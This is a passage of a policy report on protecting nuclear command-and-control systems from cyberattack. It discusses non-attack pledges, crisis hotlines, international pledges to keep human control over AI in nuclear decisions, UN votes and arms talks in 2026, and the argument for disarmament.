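Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer see another benefit in states promising not to attack nuclear systems, even without verification. A victim could then more easily assume that an intruder was a terrorist or criminal, and might not retaliate against another state. But a government that broke its promise would also benefit from that assumption.

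The most dependable effect may be within each government. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer want leaders and lower-level officials to understand that attacking nuclear systems could have catastrophic results. A government that took this seriously could require its hackers to get approval from the top before entering these systems. That would prevent some reckless and accidental operations without inspections abroad. It would not stop a government that had decided the advantage was worth the risk.

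### Crisis lines that survive an attack

A government that receives a warning that seems unlikely to be true may want to ask the other side about it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis harder to manage. The cyberattack that produced a false warning could also disable a modern hotline. In Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's scenario, for example, Russian commanders cannot reach the Americans.

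The Institute for Security and Technology describes its CATALINK project as "a resilient global communications system" to keep conflicts from starting or getting worse (Cortino, *IST at STRATCOM*, 2026).

A crisis line could survive an attack on NC3 only if it used different equipment and routes. Each government would also have to be sure who was sending the messages. Written messages protected by codes would be harder to fake than a phone call, now that AI can imitate a leader's voice. Both sides would need to inspect the equipment, since neither would trust a device that only the other had examined.

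Such a line would cost little compared with the rest of NC3. Its main weakness is that a government that had launched a surprise attack would also deny it, so the other side would learn very little from a denial alone. Visible actions, such as calling back bombers, would be more convincing. A line would help more when both governments want to avoid war but one does not know what is happening, for example after a third party has hacked its warning system. It would also help them end a war.

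However, a president with less than ten minutes to decide may not have time to reach a foreign leader, let alone check what that leader says. A crisis line is therefore much more useful to a country that has given up launch under attack.

### Pledges of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call China's agreement "a valuable first step". The 2024 agreement covers less than the 2022 promise because it does not mention the warnings and advice that inform a decision.

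According to Kimball, Russia said in a May 2026 report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". Russia could say this and still keep Perimeter, which most accounts say has a crew. The United States promised the same conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", again for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

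#### The votes at the United Nations

Most nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept a common rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of NC3 until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they keep that control. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

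Oddly, the United States, Britain and France voted against a principle they had already accepted. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its objection that the broader text could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI. Britain and France did not oppose that text, so they probably objected to something specific in the nuclear one. They may have disliked the request to publish their policies, or the statement that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee safety.

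The General Assembly put AI in NC3 on its agenda again for the session that began in 2026. In October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, a separate subject from NC3 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB.

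#### What the pledges leave out

A pledge of human control would stop a government from building a machine that could launch by itself if someone fed it false information. It would do little about the systems already in use, where a person could still act on such information. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that an unintended launch would remain a real danger even if AI could never take over the weapons.

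The pledges are also hard to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to check whether other countries' weapons are under human control. An inspector might see that an officer has to turn a key, but not whether the officer has orders to turn it whenever a light comes on.

More specific promises would be more useful. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". Kimball suggests several:

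- Engineers would keep AI that assists with early warning physically disconnected from launch systems.
- Planners would not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in peacetime or during a nuclear war.
- Governments would report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in NC3.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends adding independent audits. Governments would probably resist giving outsiders much access, for the same reason they would not let inspectors search for hackers. They could carry out the first two safeguards on their own, but rivals would still have to trust that they had done so.

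The ban on AI in targeting would also limit uses that armed forces want. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, because they help it analyse large amounts of data.

#### The latest talks

Governments have negotiated little on these safeguards. In June 2026 they met in Geneva for an informal exchange on military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Kimball calls the exchanges inconclusive.

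The 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree on a final document, for the third time in a row. Kimball blames the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. He says they removed every passage that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations, or even to urgent discussions. The United States said it had proposed talks among several countries on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball considers the offer vague and wants the United States to start separate talks with Russia and China immediately, because five countries with very different forces may take a long time to agree.

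In November 2026 Arms Control Today reported that the nuclear-weapon states were consulting one another while President Trump spoke of denuclearisation. These consultations could lead to an agreement on NC3, but they are not yet negotiations for one.

### Disarmament

Borja and Ramana (2018), in *The argument from cyberspace for eliminating nuclear weapons*, draw the most far-reaching conclusion from the cyber threat, that only abolishing the weapons can prevent an eventual catastrophe. They argue that NC3, like other technologies prone to large, unpredictable accidents, combines complicated, interacting parts with very little time to decide. Better security, in their view, can reduce the risk but never remove it.

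The argument depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose, to use an invented number, that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a cyberattack or computer fault leads to nuclear war. If that chance never changes, the total risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if better safeguards halve the yearly chance every decade, the total never exceeds about 18 per cent, however long the weapons exist.

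So a small remaining risk does not make a catastrophe inevitable. But 18 per cent would still be a terrible gamble, and nobody can promise that the risk will keep falling while hackers and their tools improve. The two causes of accidents that Borja and Ramana identify also suggest less drastic remedies. Ending launch under attack would give leaders more time, and simpler networks would have fewer parts that could interact unexpectedly.

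Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the worst consequence of hacking NC3, since nobody could trick a government into firing weapons it did not have. Supporters of nuclear deterrence object that it would also remove the threat that discourages nuclear powers from attacking one another. A country that cheated or rearmed first could have a great advantage, so the others would need a reliable way to detect hidden weapons.

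Moving toward zero nuclear weapons could also be dangerous. Smaller arsenals would put more countries in North Korea's position, with few enough missiles to tempt an enemy to try to disarm them completely. As arsenals shrank, governments would therefore need more secure backups and more time to decide.

The nuclear powers are not moving towards eliminating their nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball proposes starting with a freeze on strategic launchers, such as missile silos and bombers. He counts fewer than 800 each in Russia and the United States, about 550 in China, and 96 in Britain and France combined. A freeze would not make the launchers harder to hack, but satellites could verify much of it, unlike a promise about software.
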